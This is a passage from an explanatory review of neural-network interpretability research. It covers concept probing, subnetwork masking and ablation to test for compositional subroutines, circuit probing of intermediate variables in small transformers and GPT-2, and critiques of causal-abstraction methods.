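where *H(O)* is the uncertainty about the objects beforehand and *H(O | Z)* is what remains after seeing the representation. In scenes with 18 objects, drawn from 64 possible pairs of colour and shape, the uncertainty was 39.9 bits. A probe recovered 19.4 of them (48.5%) from the single summary vector of DINOv2, a vision transformer, and 36.8 (92.2%) from the vectors for all the image patches.

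In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models bind features using position-based indices that do not depend on what the object is. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism, which is evidence that the models use binding information and do not merely contain it. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) eliminated binding errors by fine-tuning models to point to objects by their coordinates, a serial strategy like the one Treisman proposed for people. Relations were harder for the older models that Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) tested in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*. After fine-tuning, ViLT reached 83.5% accuracy on new pairs of colour and shape when choosing among swapped labels, but only 25.5% on left and right, where guessing gives 20%.

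### Concepts in a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent acts on what it recognises, so researchers can check whether it uses a concept as well as whether it represents one. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tests for both in a version of AlphaZero, an agent that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The agent played Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and try to build a chain across the board. The concepts were nine patterns that human players learn. In a bridge, for example, two empty cells lie between a player's pieces, and if the opponent fills one, the player connects through the other.

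To find out whether the network represented a pattern, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards per concept. A probe may succeed just by memorising boards, so they also trained probes on boards whose cells they had scrambled in a consistent way, which kept the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex:

*selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards*

To test whether the agent used the pattern, the researchers built, for each concept, 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it made the right reply.

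By the end of training, the agent used every pattern that helps a player connect. But in about 25% of the tests it wasted moves on dead cells, which can no longer affect the result, perhaps because a wasted move makes no difference when the game is already decided. Surprisingly, the agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes improved. This suggests that the search discovered the patterns first and the network learned them later by imitating the search. Patterns that could win at once were clearest in the final layers, and longer-term ones in the middle layers.

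Together, the two methods give some evidence that the agent uses the information it has, but that evidence is not conclusive. The researchers did not test whether damaging the network's representation of a bridge would make the agent misplay one. An agent could also treat all the forced boards as cases of stopping an opponent who is about to win.

### Other theories, other tests

The Hex study defined a concept more loosely than Fodor did, as a useful template that generalises across board positions. A network that fails Fodor's conditions may still have concepts under another theory. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat many categories as a matter of degree, judging a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin is. According to prototype theories, a concept is a summary of typical features, and things fall under it if they are similar enough.

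A test based on such a theory would compare a network's confidence with people's judgements of how typical each example is. It would not require clean modularity, because one feature's importance could depend on the others. Nor would it penalise a network for recognising a dax by overall resemblance without first identifying "oval". The bird classifier's success with the wrong attributes is less of a problem on this view, though a prototype of a blackbird should still include the features blackbirds have.

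Fodor's main objection was that prototypes do not combine. A guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish, so nobody could work out the prototype of "pet fish" from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". Yet people readily understand phrases they have never heard. The dispute therefore depends on how much of human thought is compositional in Fodor's strict sense, and experiments on networks cannot settle that question.

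Lovering and Pavlick argued that most of the conditions they tested are fairly uncontroversial and would carry over to theories other than Fodor's, which they did not claim was right. They acknowledged that modularity is a strong assumption. Fodor's conditions also leave out how much experience a learner needs, which matters when a probe does better after seeing more classes. Theories of child development, such as Susan Carey's, could supply tests of how much experience is needed. Binding matters whichever theory is right, because even a prototype of "red cube" has to match a single object that is both red and a cube, not the colour of one object and the shape of another.

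## Masking and ablating subnetworks to find subroutines

Lovering and Pavlick's deletions changed only a network's final vector and left the question of causality open. Lepori and colleagues intervened on the weights instead, because the weights carry out every step of the computation. They asked whether a network that learns a composite task breaks it into subroutines, computes each in a separable part of its weights, and combines the results. They called this property structural compositionality. A network without it might match each new input to stored templates without treating the parts of the task separately.

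To test whether a set of weights implements one of two subroutines, the researchers run it on its own and also remove it from the network. On its own, it should compute that subroutine and fail at the other. Without it, the remaining network should lose that subroutine and keep the other. Neuropsychologists reason similarly when they infer from patients with different brain injuries that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

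### The odd-one-out task

In the task that Lepori and colleagues use to explain the method, a network receives four pictures and has to pick the odd one out. Each picture shows two shapes. In three of the pictures, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule, because the shapes touch without one being inside the other, or one is inside without touching, or neither condition holds. The rule is a conjunction of two simpler ones:

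*Inside-Contact = Inside AND Contact*

The network turns each picture into a vector, compares the vectors in pairs, and chooses the picture that is least similar to the rest. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Train a base model on the full rule until it is more than 90% accurate.
2. Freeze its weights and learn a mask for one subroutine, say Inside. In this training task three pictures have one shape inside the other, whether or not they touch, and the odd one does not.
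3. Test the resulting subnetwork on both subroutines. In both tests the three ordinary pictures satisfy the whole rule, as they did when the base model was learning. In the Inside test, the shapes in the odd picture touch but neither is inside the other. In the Contact test, one is inside the other but they don't touch.
4. Invert the mask, so that the subnetwork's weights become zero and the others return, and repeat both tests.

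The researchers then do the same for Contact. The result for each network is a difference:

*score = accuracy on the target subroutine − accuracy on the other subroutine*

Suppose the Inside subnetwork is right 95% of the time on the Inside test and 30% of the time on the Contact test, for a score of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and the network left after ablation is right 35% of the time on Inside and 90% on Contact, for a score of −0.55. Structural compositionality predicts this pattern, with a positive score for the subnetwork and a negative score for the remaining network. If the network had learned only the combination, the weights that detect Inside would also detect Contact, and both scores would be close to zero.

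Guessing among four pictures gives 25% accuracy, so Lepori and colleagues raised any lower score to 25% before subtracting one test's accuracy from the other's. Otherwise, a network that could do neither task but happened to score 10% on one test and 25% on the other would seem to have a selective deficit.

### Learning the mask

A mask gives each weight a one (keep) or a zero (remove). ResNet50, a convolutional network in the study, has about 27.9 million weights to mask, so nobody can try every combination. Ordinary training can't search for the mask directly either, because it works by small adjustments and each mask value must be exactly zero or one.

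Lepori and colleagues used continuous sparsification, which Savarese, Silva and Maire introduced in 2020 as a way to shrink networks. The method gives every weight *w* a second number *s* and replaces the weight with

*w × σ(β × s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so at first the mask consists of dimmers rather than switches. Training leaves *w* alone and adjusts only *s*, to make this sum as small as possible:

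*error on the subroutine + λ × (sum of σ(β × s) over all weights)*

The second term is a sparsity penalty. Without it, the mask could keep the whole network, and removing that subnetwork would leave nothing to test. The researchers set λ to 0.00000001, so keeping all 27.9 million weights would add about 0.28 to the sum.

The number β sets how sharply the mask separates weights. When β is 1, a weight with an *s* of 0.05 keeps 51% of its strength, and one with an *s* of −0.05 keeps 49%. Lepori and colleagues raised β after every pass through the data until it reached 200, when the first weight keeps more than 99.99% of its strength and the second keeps less than 0.01%. Finally, they made the mask exactly binary by keeping only the weights whose *s* is above zero.

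Two of their choices made separable parts easier to detect. They trained the base models without dropout, which switches off random units during training, because dropout makes a network more robust to losing a subnetwork. They also tried up to 24 settings of the masking procedure for each model and subroutine. Among the masks that reached 90% accuracy on their own task, they picked the settings for which ablating the subnetwork caused the most selective drop in performance on a validation set. They measured the final scores on separate test examples, which guards against settings that did well on the validation set by chance. Still, the published scores come from the settings that made each network look most modular, so they don't describe a typical mask.

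Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) turned the procedure into a Python library, *NeuroSurgeon*, that works with common models such as BERT, GPT-2 and ResNet. It can find masks by continuous sparsification, by an older method that samples masks at random while learning them, or by a simple baseline that removes the smallest weights. Users can mask weights or whole neurons and visualize the results layer by layer. In the accompanying example, a two-layer transformer had learned both addition and multiplication. The subnetworks for the two operations overlapped almost completely in the first layer's feedforward block and very little in the second's.

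### Results for pictures and sentences

The study covered three picture rules, each combining two of Inside, Contact and Number (whether a picture contains a given number of shapes). For each rule, Lepori and colleagues trained three copies of ResNet50 and three of Wide ResNet50, which has more channels per layer. They learned three masks for each subroutine in each model. They also tried 16 configurations of a vision transformer, ViT, but none reached the required 90% on any rule, so the vision results concern only convolutional networks. The best ViT results were 86% on Number-Contact, 54% on Inside-Number and 46% on Inside-Contact.

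The language experiments used BERT-Small, a version of BERT with four layers, and sets of four sentences. One rule concerned subject-verb agreement. In its singular version, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, as in "the farmer near the parent is old", and in the fourth either the subject or the verb was plural. One subroutine recognised whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other did this for the verb. The second rule had the same structure but concerned agreement between reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves", and their antecedents, the nouns they refer to.

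All the subnetworks did reliably better on their own subroutine than on the other one. After ablation, however, the remaining network showed a statistically reliable difference in performance between the two subroutines in eight of the 16 combinations of architecture, rule and subroutine. The table gives the results for ResNet50 and BERT-Small. "Selective loss" means that the difference after ablation was reliably different from zero (p < 0.05), and the last column compares it with the difference in a network with random weights.

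| Rule | Subroutine removed | Network | Selective loss | Differs from random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | Inside | ResNet50 | no | no |
| Inside-Contact | Contact | ResNet50 | no | no |
| Inside-Number | Inside | ResNet50 | yes | yes |
| Inside-Number | Number | ResNet50 | yes | yes |
| Number-Contact | Contact | ResNet50 | yes | yes |
| Number-Contact | Number | ResNet50 | no | no |
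| Subject-verb agreement | Subject | BERT-Small | yes | yes |
| Subject-verb agreement | Verb | BERT-Small | no | yes |
| Reflexive pronouns | Pronoun | BERT-Small | yes | yes |
| Reflexive pronouns | Antecedent | BERT-Small | yes | yes |

In ResNet50, the two Inside-Number subroutines clearly had separable weights. The model gave no reliable result on Inside-Contact, the rule used to explain the method. One of the three copies never learned Inside-Contact well enough (it stopped at 75.9%), so this test had less data than the others. Wide ResNet50 showed a reliable selective loss only for Contact, and did so under both rules that include it.

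On Number-Contact, only Contact behaved as a module. Lepori and colleagues suggested that the network computed Contact in a small, separate subnetwork and Number more diffusely. The mask sizes they reported fit this less well, since in two of the three models the Contact masks kept many times more weights than the Number masks. Another possibility is that a small set of weights is enough to compute Number but other weights can compute it too, so removing the set would have little effect on the network.

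The researchers also compared networks trained from scratch with pretrained ones. Pretrained copies of BERT-Small lost their abilities more selectively after ablation, and their results varied less between runs, except on the singular version of the pronoun rule, which two of the three pretrained copies failed to learn. Pretraining made no clear difference for ResNet50. BERT-Small had been pretrained on a large body of text, while ResNet50 had seen only pictures from the three tasks and had learned to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. Because the two kinds of pretraining were so different, these results do not show that language and vision differ.

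### Working subnetworks in random weights

A mask with millions of switches can learn a task by itself. Earlier researchers had found that even untrained networks with random weights contain subnetworks that perform well once a mask selects them. If masks alone could produce the results in the table, those results would not be evidence of what the network had learned in training.

Lepori and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on untrained copies of ResNet50 and BERT-Small. Masking again produced subnetworks that did better on the target subroutine than on the other one. For ResNet50, none of the six subnetwork scores differed reliably from those of the trained networks, so in vision this better performance on the target subroutine is not evidence of learned structure.

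The ablations separated trained from random networks in seven of the ten comparisons. Removing the subnetwork from an untrained ResNet50 left accuracy at chance on both subroutines. Removing it from an untrained BERT-Small often left a network that was better at the target subroutine, the opposite of what a compositional network should show. This explains the odd row for verbs in the table, where the trained BERT-Small's loss after the ablation was not reliably selective but still differed from the reversed pattern in the random network.

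The control has two weaknesses. The random networks used the masking settings that suited the trained ones, with no search for the settings that would make the random networks look most modular. An untrained network also has no ability for ablation to remove, so it is a weak baseline for an ablation test. Removing a random set of weights of the same size from the trained network would be a closer comparison.

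### One subnetwork or many

Even in a trained network, a mask that passes the tests may be one of many that would. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average each allowed more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Training networks on more functions at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, but multiple explanations remained common.

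Lepori and colleagues have a partial answer. Besides testing whether a subnetwork succeeded, they measured how much their masks agreed in one ResNet50 model trained on Inside-Number. They used intersection over union, the number of weights that two or more masks share divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. The three Inside masks were nearly identical, with values of 0.96 to 0.99 in every layer. The three Number masks agreed much less, at 0.13 to 0.52, so the procedure found a somewhat different subnetwork for Number each time.

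The overlap between the two subroutines in the convolutional layers was only 0.03 to 0.12. Lepori and colleagues took this as support for modularity, but sparse masks overlap little even by chance. The masks in this model kept roughly 27% of the weights for Inside and 15% for Number, and two random selections of those sizes would have an intersection over union of about 0.11. The low overlap is compatible with separate modules, but the selective loss after ablation is stronger evidence for them.

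A failed test is also hard to interpret, since masks can only keep or remove individual weights, and a network might keep two computations apart while spreading each over the same units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separation at three levels. The strictest requires different computations to use different neurons. The next allows a rotation of the activation space, so that a computation can occupy a set of directions that each involve many neurons. The loosest allows a more general linear transformation. In vision models, language models and recurrent networks, they often found clear separation between directions where there was none between neurons. ResNet50's failure on Number, for instance, does not rule out this kind of separation.

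### Separate parts without reuse

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires a system to have separate parts and to reuse them in related thoughts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had already used learned masks to test for this. They distinguished specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, from reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function.

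They found some specialisation in a network that could add or multiply two numbers. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers and fewer in between. To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, *a + b* and *c + d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition twice, although one adder would have been enough. In a recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. In a feedforward network, accuracy was 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second.

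This experiment bears on the Brown study's ablation test because a network with two copies of the same adder shows the selective loss that Lepori and colleagues count as evidence of modularity. Such a loss means that two computations depend on different weights, but the network may still lack a general part that it uses wherever it needs the same computation.

Csordás and colleagues also examined SCAN, the set of commands such as "jump twice" on which Lake and Baroni's networks had failed. They trained networks on the full range of commands, so the networks had seen enough to solve them all. Then they learned masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only on its own. If the networks had used general rules, solving the restricted set would have required all of those rules, and the masks would have kept them. Instead the subnetworks did poorly on the remaining commands, and in one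 network the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned weights specific to particular combinations. They suspected that routing was the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to carry numbers from different places to the adder in the same format, and ordinary weights cannot easily move information without also changing it.

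Lepori and colleagues replied that this work had not looked for subnetworks that compute specific subroutines, such as a general "repeat" that turns "jump twice" into two jumps. They had looked for such subroutines and found them. This does not settle whether networks reuse subroutines, because each of their networks learned only one rule. Different networks learned Inside-Contact and Inside-Number, so no network needed Inside for more than one rule. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) cites both results and calls the evidence on modularity mixed.

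Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, came closer to a test of reuse. They trained one transformer on ten ways of editing a string, including copying, reversing and repeating it, and adapted continuous sparsification to mask activations instead of weights. They replaced each removed activation with its average value. They tested the method on small transformers built to contain known circuits, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits.

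The circuits for repeating a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and echoing its last symbol could also copy a string. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. This overlap is consistent with the other circuits reusing a copying step, though shared neurons do not prove that they do. The researchers also merged circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo a string, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The full model could already echo, however, so the merger may have restored that ability rather than built it from parts. The union was also less accurate than the repeat circuit at copying strings, at 80% compared with 90%.

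Whether such parts form may depend on how strongly training pushes a network's weights towards zero. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five related calculations (*a + b*, *a × b*, *a²*, *b²* and *a × (a + b)*) with a penalty on the size of the weights. Without the penalty, the weights that mattered for each calculation were spread widely and only partly preserved it. With a stronger penalty, compact subnetworks preserved each calculation almost fully.

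The researchers also measured how concentrated each weight's importance was on one calculation, with higher values meaning more specialisation. In the deepest hidden block, the median rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first block stayed less specialised, which suggests that the calculations shared their early steps. Shi and colleagues then connected extracted parts through different pathways and reproduced a composite calculation without retraining. The parts were therefore reusable in principle, although the researchers, rather than the network, connected them.

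### Modules and new combinations

Lepori and colleagues left open how structural compositionality relates to generalisation. Their base models saw every kind of picture in training, so they had no unfamiliar combinations to handle. Theoretical work suggests that separate parts help, but only alongside other conditions. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks with separate processing channels learned the component functions of a task and generalised far beyond their training data, while fully connected networks showed a large generalisation gap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes three conditions that together guarantee compositional generalisation. The network's structure must match that of the task, and its internal representations must be unambiguous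 on the training data and no more detailed than necessary. In the paper's experiment, violating any one of these conditions made a network fail to generalise.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used masks to study a transformer on combinations it had not seen. The model had to translate sentences into Japanese or convert them to logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The model was almost perfect on familiar structures but got 47% of the new translations and 55% of the new formulas right. A subnetwork of the model, with no change to its weights, reached 91% on both.

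Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the subnetwork's activations to test whether it was a compositional solution that the rest of the model had obscured. When they erased all information about how words group into phrases, accuracy fell almost to zero, so the subnetwork depended on grammar. When they erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, which a compositional solution would need, accuracy fell much less. They concluded that the subnetwork relied partly on a shortcut, which it had acquired early in training.

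The result also shows that masks are limited evidence of competence. Kumon and Yanaka trained the masks on examples of the new structure and tested them on others, so the masks may have selected weights that the model would never have relied on by itself. When the phrases modified subjects instead, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the full model got almost nothing right, and the subnetworks reached only 57% on translation and 12% on formulas.

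*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic view of ordinary training. The researchers studied small networks that draw a picture, such as a skull, by computing the colour at each position. They changed one weight at a time slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. The compositional score was the share of weights for which it did. Standard training seldom produced networks with stable parts, and did so only at particular depths and with particular patterns of connections.

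This finding and the Brown result need not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Do and colleagues tested whether a network's output keeps its meaning under small disturbances. Lepori and colleagues tested whether removing a large set of weights damages one subroutine more than another. A network could pass the second test even if almost any disturbance made it draw a poor skull.

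### Simple rules, named in advance

The Brown rules are also about as simple as composite rules can be. Each one is a conjunction of two features, so a network never has to feed the result of one subroutine into another or keep track of which part plays which role. Even grammatical agreement, which normally requires comparing a subject with its verb, was reduced to this form. Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into singular and plural sets so that a pretrained model would not have to treat two grammatical sentences as unlike each other. In the singular set, the model only had to check that the subject was singular and that the verb was singular. The subject was also always the second word, so a model could find its number without parsing the sentence. They accepted this because they were studying how a network arranges its subroutines, and made no claim about how it computes any particular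 one.

They also acknowledged that a researcher has to name the subroutines before looking for them. If a network divides a task in a way nobody has thought of, masks for Inside and Contact may miss its real parts. Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, is meant to avoid this problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes its aim as splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, while using as few components as possible to produce the output for any one input. Removing the components an input does not need should not change the answer.

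*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adds that each component should be as simple as possible. According to the paper, researchers had recently scaled the method from toy models to a four-block transformer with 28 million weights outside its word embeddings. The targeted version reduces the computation further by recovering only the components that process a chosen set of inputs. A researcher still has to work out afterwards what each component does, but can find components that no hypothesis predicted. Lepori's next method, circuit probing, still started from a hypothesis, this time about the intermediate variables that a network might compute on the way to its answer.

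## Testing which intermediate variables a network computes

An intermediate variable is a quantity that an algorithm computes on the way to its answer. Two algorithms can give the same answer for every input but use different intermediate variables. To find *a² − b²*, one person might square both numbers and subtract, while another might multiply *a + b* by *a − b*. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, the first person computes 25 and 9, the second computes 8 and 2, and both get 16. The answers alone can't show which method a person or a network used.

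Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) proposed circuit probing in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*. The method tests whether part of a network computes a variable the researcher has specified, and identifies the weights that compute it. The researcher doesn't need a complete account of the algorithm, which matters for language. A language model clearly benefits from tracking whether a subject is singular or plural, but nobody can list everything else that affects its next word.

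### How circuit probing works

Lepori and colleagues reasoned that if some neurons in an attention or feedforward block compute the number of the subject, the updates that those neurons alone add to the residual stream should fall into two groups, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a variable and label a set of inputs with its value, such as "singular" or "plural".
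2. Freeze the network and learn a mask that keeps or removes whole neurons in one block, so that inputs with the same label produce similar updates.
3. Pick one update at random for each value of the variable, and label held-out inputs according to which of these examples their own update most resembles.
4. Invert the mask, so that the block loses the circuit and keeps everything else, and measure how the network's behaviour changes.

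In step 2, the training procedure tries to maximise this quantity, averaged over inputs:

*(sum of e^similarity to inputs with the same label) / (sum of e^similarity to all other inputs) − λ × (neurons kept)*

Suppose there are four sentences, two singular and two plural. If all the updates are equally similar, the fraction is 1/3 for each sentence. If updates with the same label point in the same direction (similarity 1) and updates with different labels point in opposite directions (similarity −1), the fraction rises to about 0.79. The penalty *λ* favours small circuits. Step 3 uses only one example per value so that the classifier has little chance to learn the variable by itself.

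### Deciding between two algorithms

To test the method, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute *a² − b²* modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). The network received each number from 0 to 112 as an arbitrary symbol. They trained it on 60% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

In the attention block, circuit probing identified *a²* and *−b²* with 99% accuracy, and *a + b* and *a − b* with 1%, so the network had apparently learned to square and subtract. Linear probes gave the same result, as did nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer and can pick up more complicated patterns.

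Removing the circuit for *a²* or *−b²* cut the network's accuracy from 100% to below 1%. This drop is limited evidence that the network computes those variables, because each circuit contained about 53% of the parameters, and losing that many might ruin any small network. The result for the other two variables is more informative, because the size penalty left their masks empty, apparently because the network had no circuits for them.

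The researchers then trained the same network further on new tasks. It learned to compute *a²* faster than a new network did and *a + b* more slowly, as expected if it already computed squares. This test involves no search inside the network, so it supports the conclusion independently.

### Modular and reusable computations

Lepori's earlier networks each learned a single rule, so they had no opportunity to reuse a subroutine. For circuit probing, he and his colleagues trained a network on two tasks that both required *a* modulo 29. The first task also required *b* modulo 31, and the second required *c* modulo 23. They removed each circuit in turn and tested the network on both tasks.

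| Variable whose circuit they removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* mod 29, circuit found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| *a* mod 29, circuit found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| *b* mod 31, needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| *c* mod 23, needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The circuit that the researchers found for *a* on one task was also essential to the other. Csordás and colleagues had not found this kind of reuse when their networks learned addition twice. Removing the circuit for *a* could also ruin both tasks by damaging the network generally, but removing the circuits for *b* and *c* did less harm to the task that didn't need them.

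The separation was only partial, since performance on the other task still fell sharply. The circuits for *b* and *c* also overlapped almost completely in one of the attention block's weight matrices, and the researchers removed weights only from the matrix where the circuits differed.

### Watching a circuit form

Some networks memorise their training examples long before they can answer new ones, a pattern called grokking. Lepori and colleagues reproduced it by training a network on a third of the possible questions about *a² + b* modulo 113. Accuracy on new questions rose slowly until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then climbed to nearly 100% by epoch 17,500.

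Circuit probing showed the circuit for *a²* forming gradually, with accuracy above 90% before epoch 10,000, so the network had built much of what it needed before this was visible in its answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2022, but they first had to work out the network's entire algorithm, while circuit probing needed only a guess about one variable. Linear and nonlinear probes would not have revealed this development, because they could read *a²* almost perfectly from near the start.

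### Where other methods give false positives

The same network can be used to check for false positives, because it does not need *b²*. Linear and nonlinear probes still decoded *b²* with 100% accuracy, because the network must represent which number *b* is and a probe can learn the square of each number. Circuit probing scored 54.9%. Chance is about 50% because two numbers usually share a square (2 and 111 both give 4 modulo 113), and the classifier already has one of each pair as an example.

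Probes can fail in this way even when the variables look like steps of a sensible algorithm. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a given digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The position *D* counts digits from the right, starting at zero, and the correct digit is

*⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B*

where the brackets mean rounding down. Linear probes at the position of the token for *D* could read both *B^D* and *N / B^D*, which suggested that the network worked through the formula in stages. Some of these quantities were almost as easy to read before training.

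The researchers then replaced the signals that the output positions received from that token with those from another question. When the other question differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed. When it differed only in *D*, the network gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The token's position contained *N / B^D*, but the output used only *D* from it. The network could still compute the formula later, at the output.

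A probe's success also doesn't show how to change a model's behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onward. Yet pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Unlike the circuit for *a²*, the probe's direction did not become reliably useful with training. But Xun tried only one simple push at one place, so the models may have used the variable in some other form.

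Lepori and colleagues also compared two methods that use a probe's findings to intervene on the network. **Amnesic probing** erases all the information about a variable that a linear probe could read, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes. In the network that computed *a² + b*, erasing *b²* lowered accuracy throughout training, though less by the end. Because *b²* can be worked out from *b*, removing it meant removing *b* too, which is part of the input. Erasing *a + b* from the network that squared and subtracted likewise cut its accuracy to about 35%. In the network with two tasks, every erasure left accuracy below 5% on both, so the results did not show which variables the tasks shared and which were separate.

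**Counterfactual embeddings** are activations that the researcher adjusts until a probe decodes a different value for a variable. If the network uses that variable, its answer should change to match. For *a² − b²*, the adjusted activations misled the linear probe every time but produced the matching answer only about 1% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the network did not use the squares. In the network with two tasks, adjusting the irrelevant variable left only about 2% of answers correct, so a researcher who looked only for a change would have wrongly concluded that the network used it. Lepori and colleagues concluded that these activations mostly mislead the probe and disrupt the network.

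Circuit probing has a similar weakness in its removal step. Removing the supposed circuit for *b²* also destroyed the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues argued that this did not undermine their conclusion, because the decoding test had already shown that the circuit did not compute *b²*. The removal test is therefore informative only if the circuit first passes the decoding test.

### Grammatical number in GPT-2

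The researchers then studied GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, language models that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text. They looked in the models for the number (singular or plural) of the subject in sentences such as "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", which should continue with "are", not "is". They also looked for the number of the noun that a reflexive pronoun refers to, as in "the consultants that the parents loved doubted themselves". Each sentence contained a distractor, a second noun that could mislead the model.

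In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit in the attention block of layer 6 made the model substantially worse at choosing the right verb or pronoun. This also held for sentences with two distractors, which were not used to find the circuit. Removing random sets of the same number of neurons from the rest of the block did not have this effect. After "The surgeons behind the dancer", the altered model still predicted ordinary continuations, but it now ranked "was" and "is" above "were". Linear probes could decode grammatical number from the early layers onward, so they did not show that this block mattered.

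The two circuits in layer 6 overlapped very little, although both carry the number of an earlier noun, so the model seems not to have reused one general mechanism for agreement. When the researchers searched for the number of the distractor, they found a circuit in the first feedforward block. Removing it reduced agreement with the subject nearly to chance, so this earlier circuit apparently extracts number from nouns whatever their role in the sentence.

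GPT-2 Medium had a circuit for reflexive pronouns in layer 7, but removing circuits from single blocks never much harmed its subject-verb agreement. Several blocks may compute the subject's number, so that the others compensate when the circuit in one is removed. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their method can provide evidence that a model performs a computation, but not that it doesn't.

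It is an open problem how far such findings carry over from one model to another. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes several ways two models could share a mechanism, such as having parts with the same function or parts at similar depths. He examined attention heads that look at the previous word in Pythia models trained from different random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time in training across models, but their positions varied more. A circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small is therefore a poor guide to whether GPT-2 Medium has a single such circuit, or where it would be.

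### Whether a search can find anything it looks for

Circuit probing and several rival methods search for a variable the researcher has already chosen. A flexible enough search may construct that variable from whatever the network contains, even if the network does not compute it. This worry has become prominent since 2023, mainly because of work on causal abstraction. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a complete algorithm and looks for an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then replaces one variable's value with its value from another input and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. Lepori and colleagues had used a version of this test as a benchmark, and it agreed with circuit probing on the variables it could test in all three arithmetic experiments.

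Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that activations still identify the input and that, for each possible answer, some activation produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the two inputs, calculate the algorithm's answer itself, and select an activation that produces that answer.

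Such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, language models had to identify the recipient in sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These maps failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. The accuracy of linear maps was closer to the models' own accuracy on the task, though sometimes higher.

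Linear maps can go wrong too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model in which one direction records whether a subject is male or female and another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on gender, so the two directions have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that "the man" has coordinates (−3, −1) and "the woman" (3, −1), and that the model chooses a plural verb whenever the second coordinate is positive. A researcher now swaps the values along a diagonal between the two directions. The difference between the sentences is (6, 0), and the part of it that lies along the diagonal is (3, 3). Adding this to "the man" gives

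*(−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)*

and the model switches to a plural verb. The swap seems to show that gender controls the verb, but the diagonal has merely connected two unrelated directions.

The team found such a "parasite feature" in Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B, where a swap appeared to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. Removing the directions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not use the feature, but not proof, because models can compensate for lost parts.

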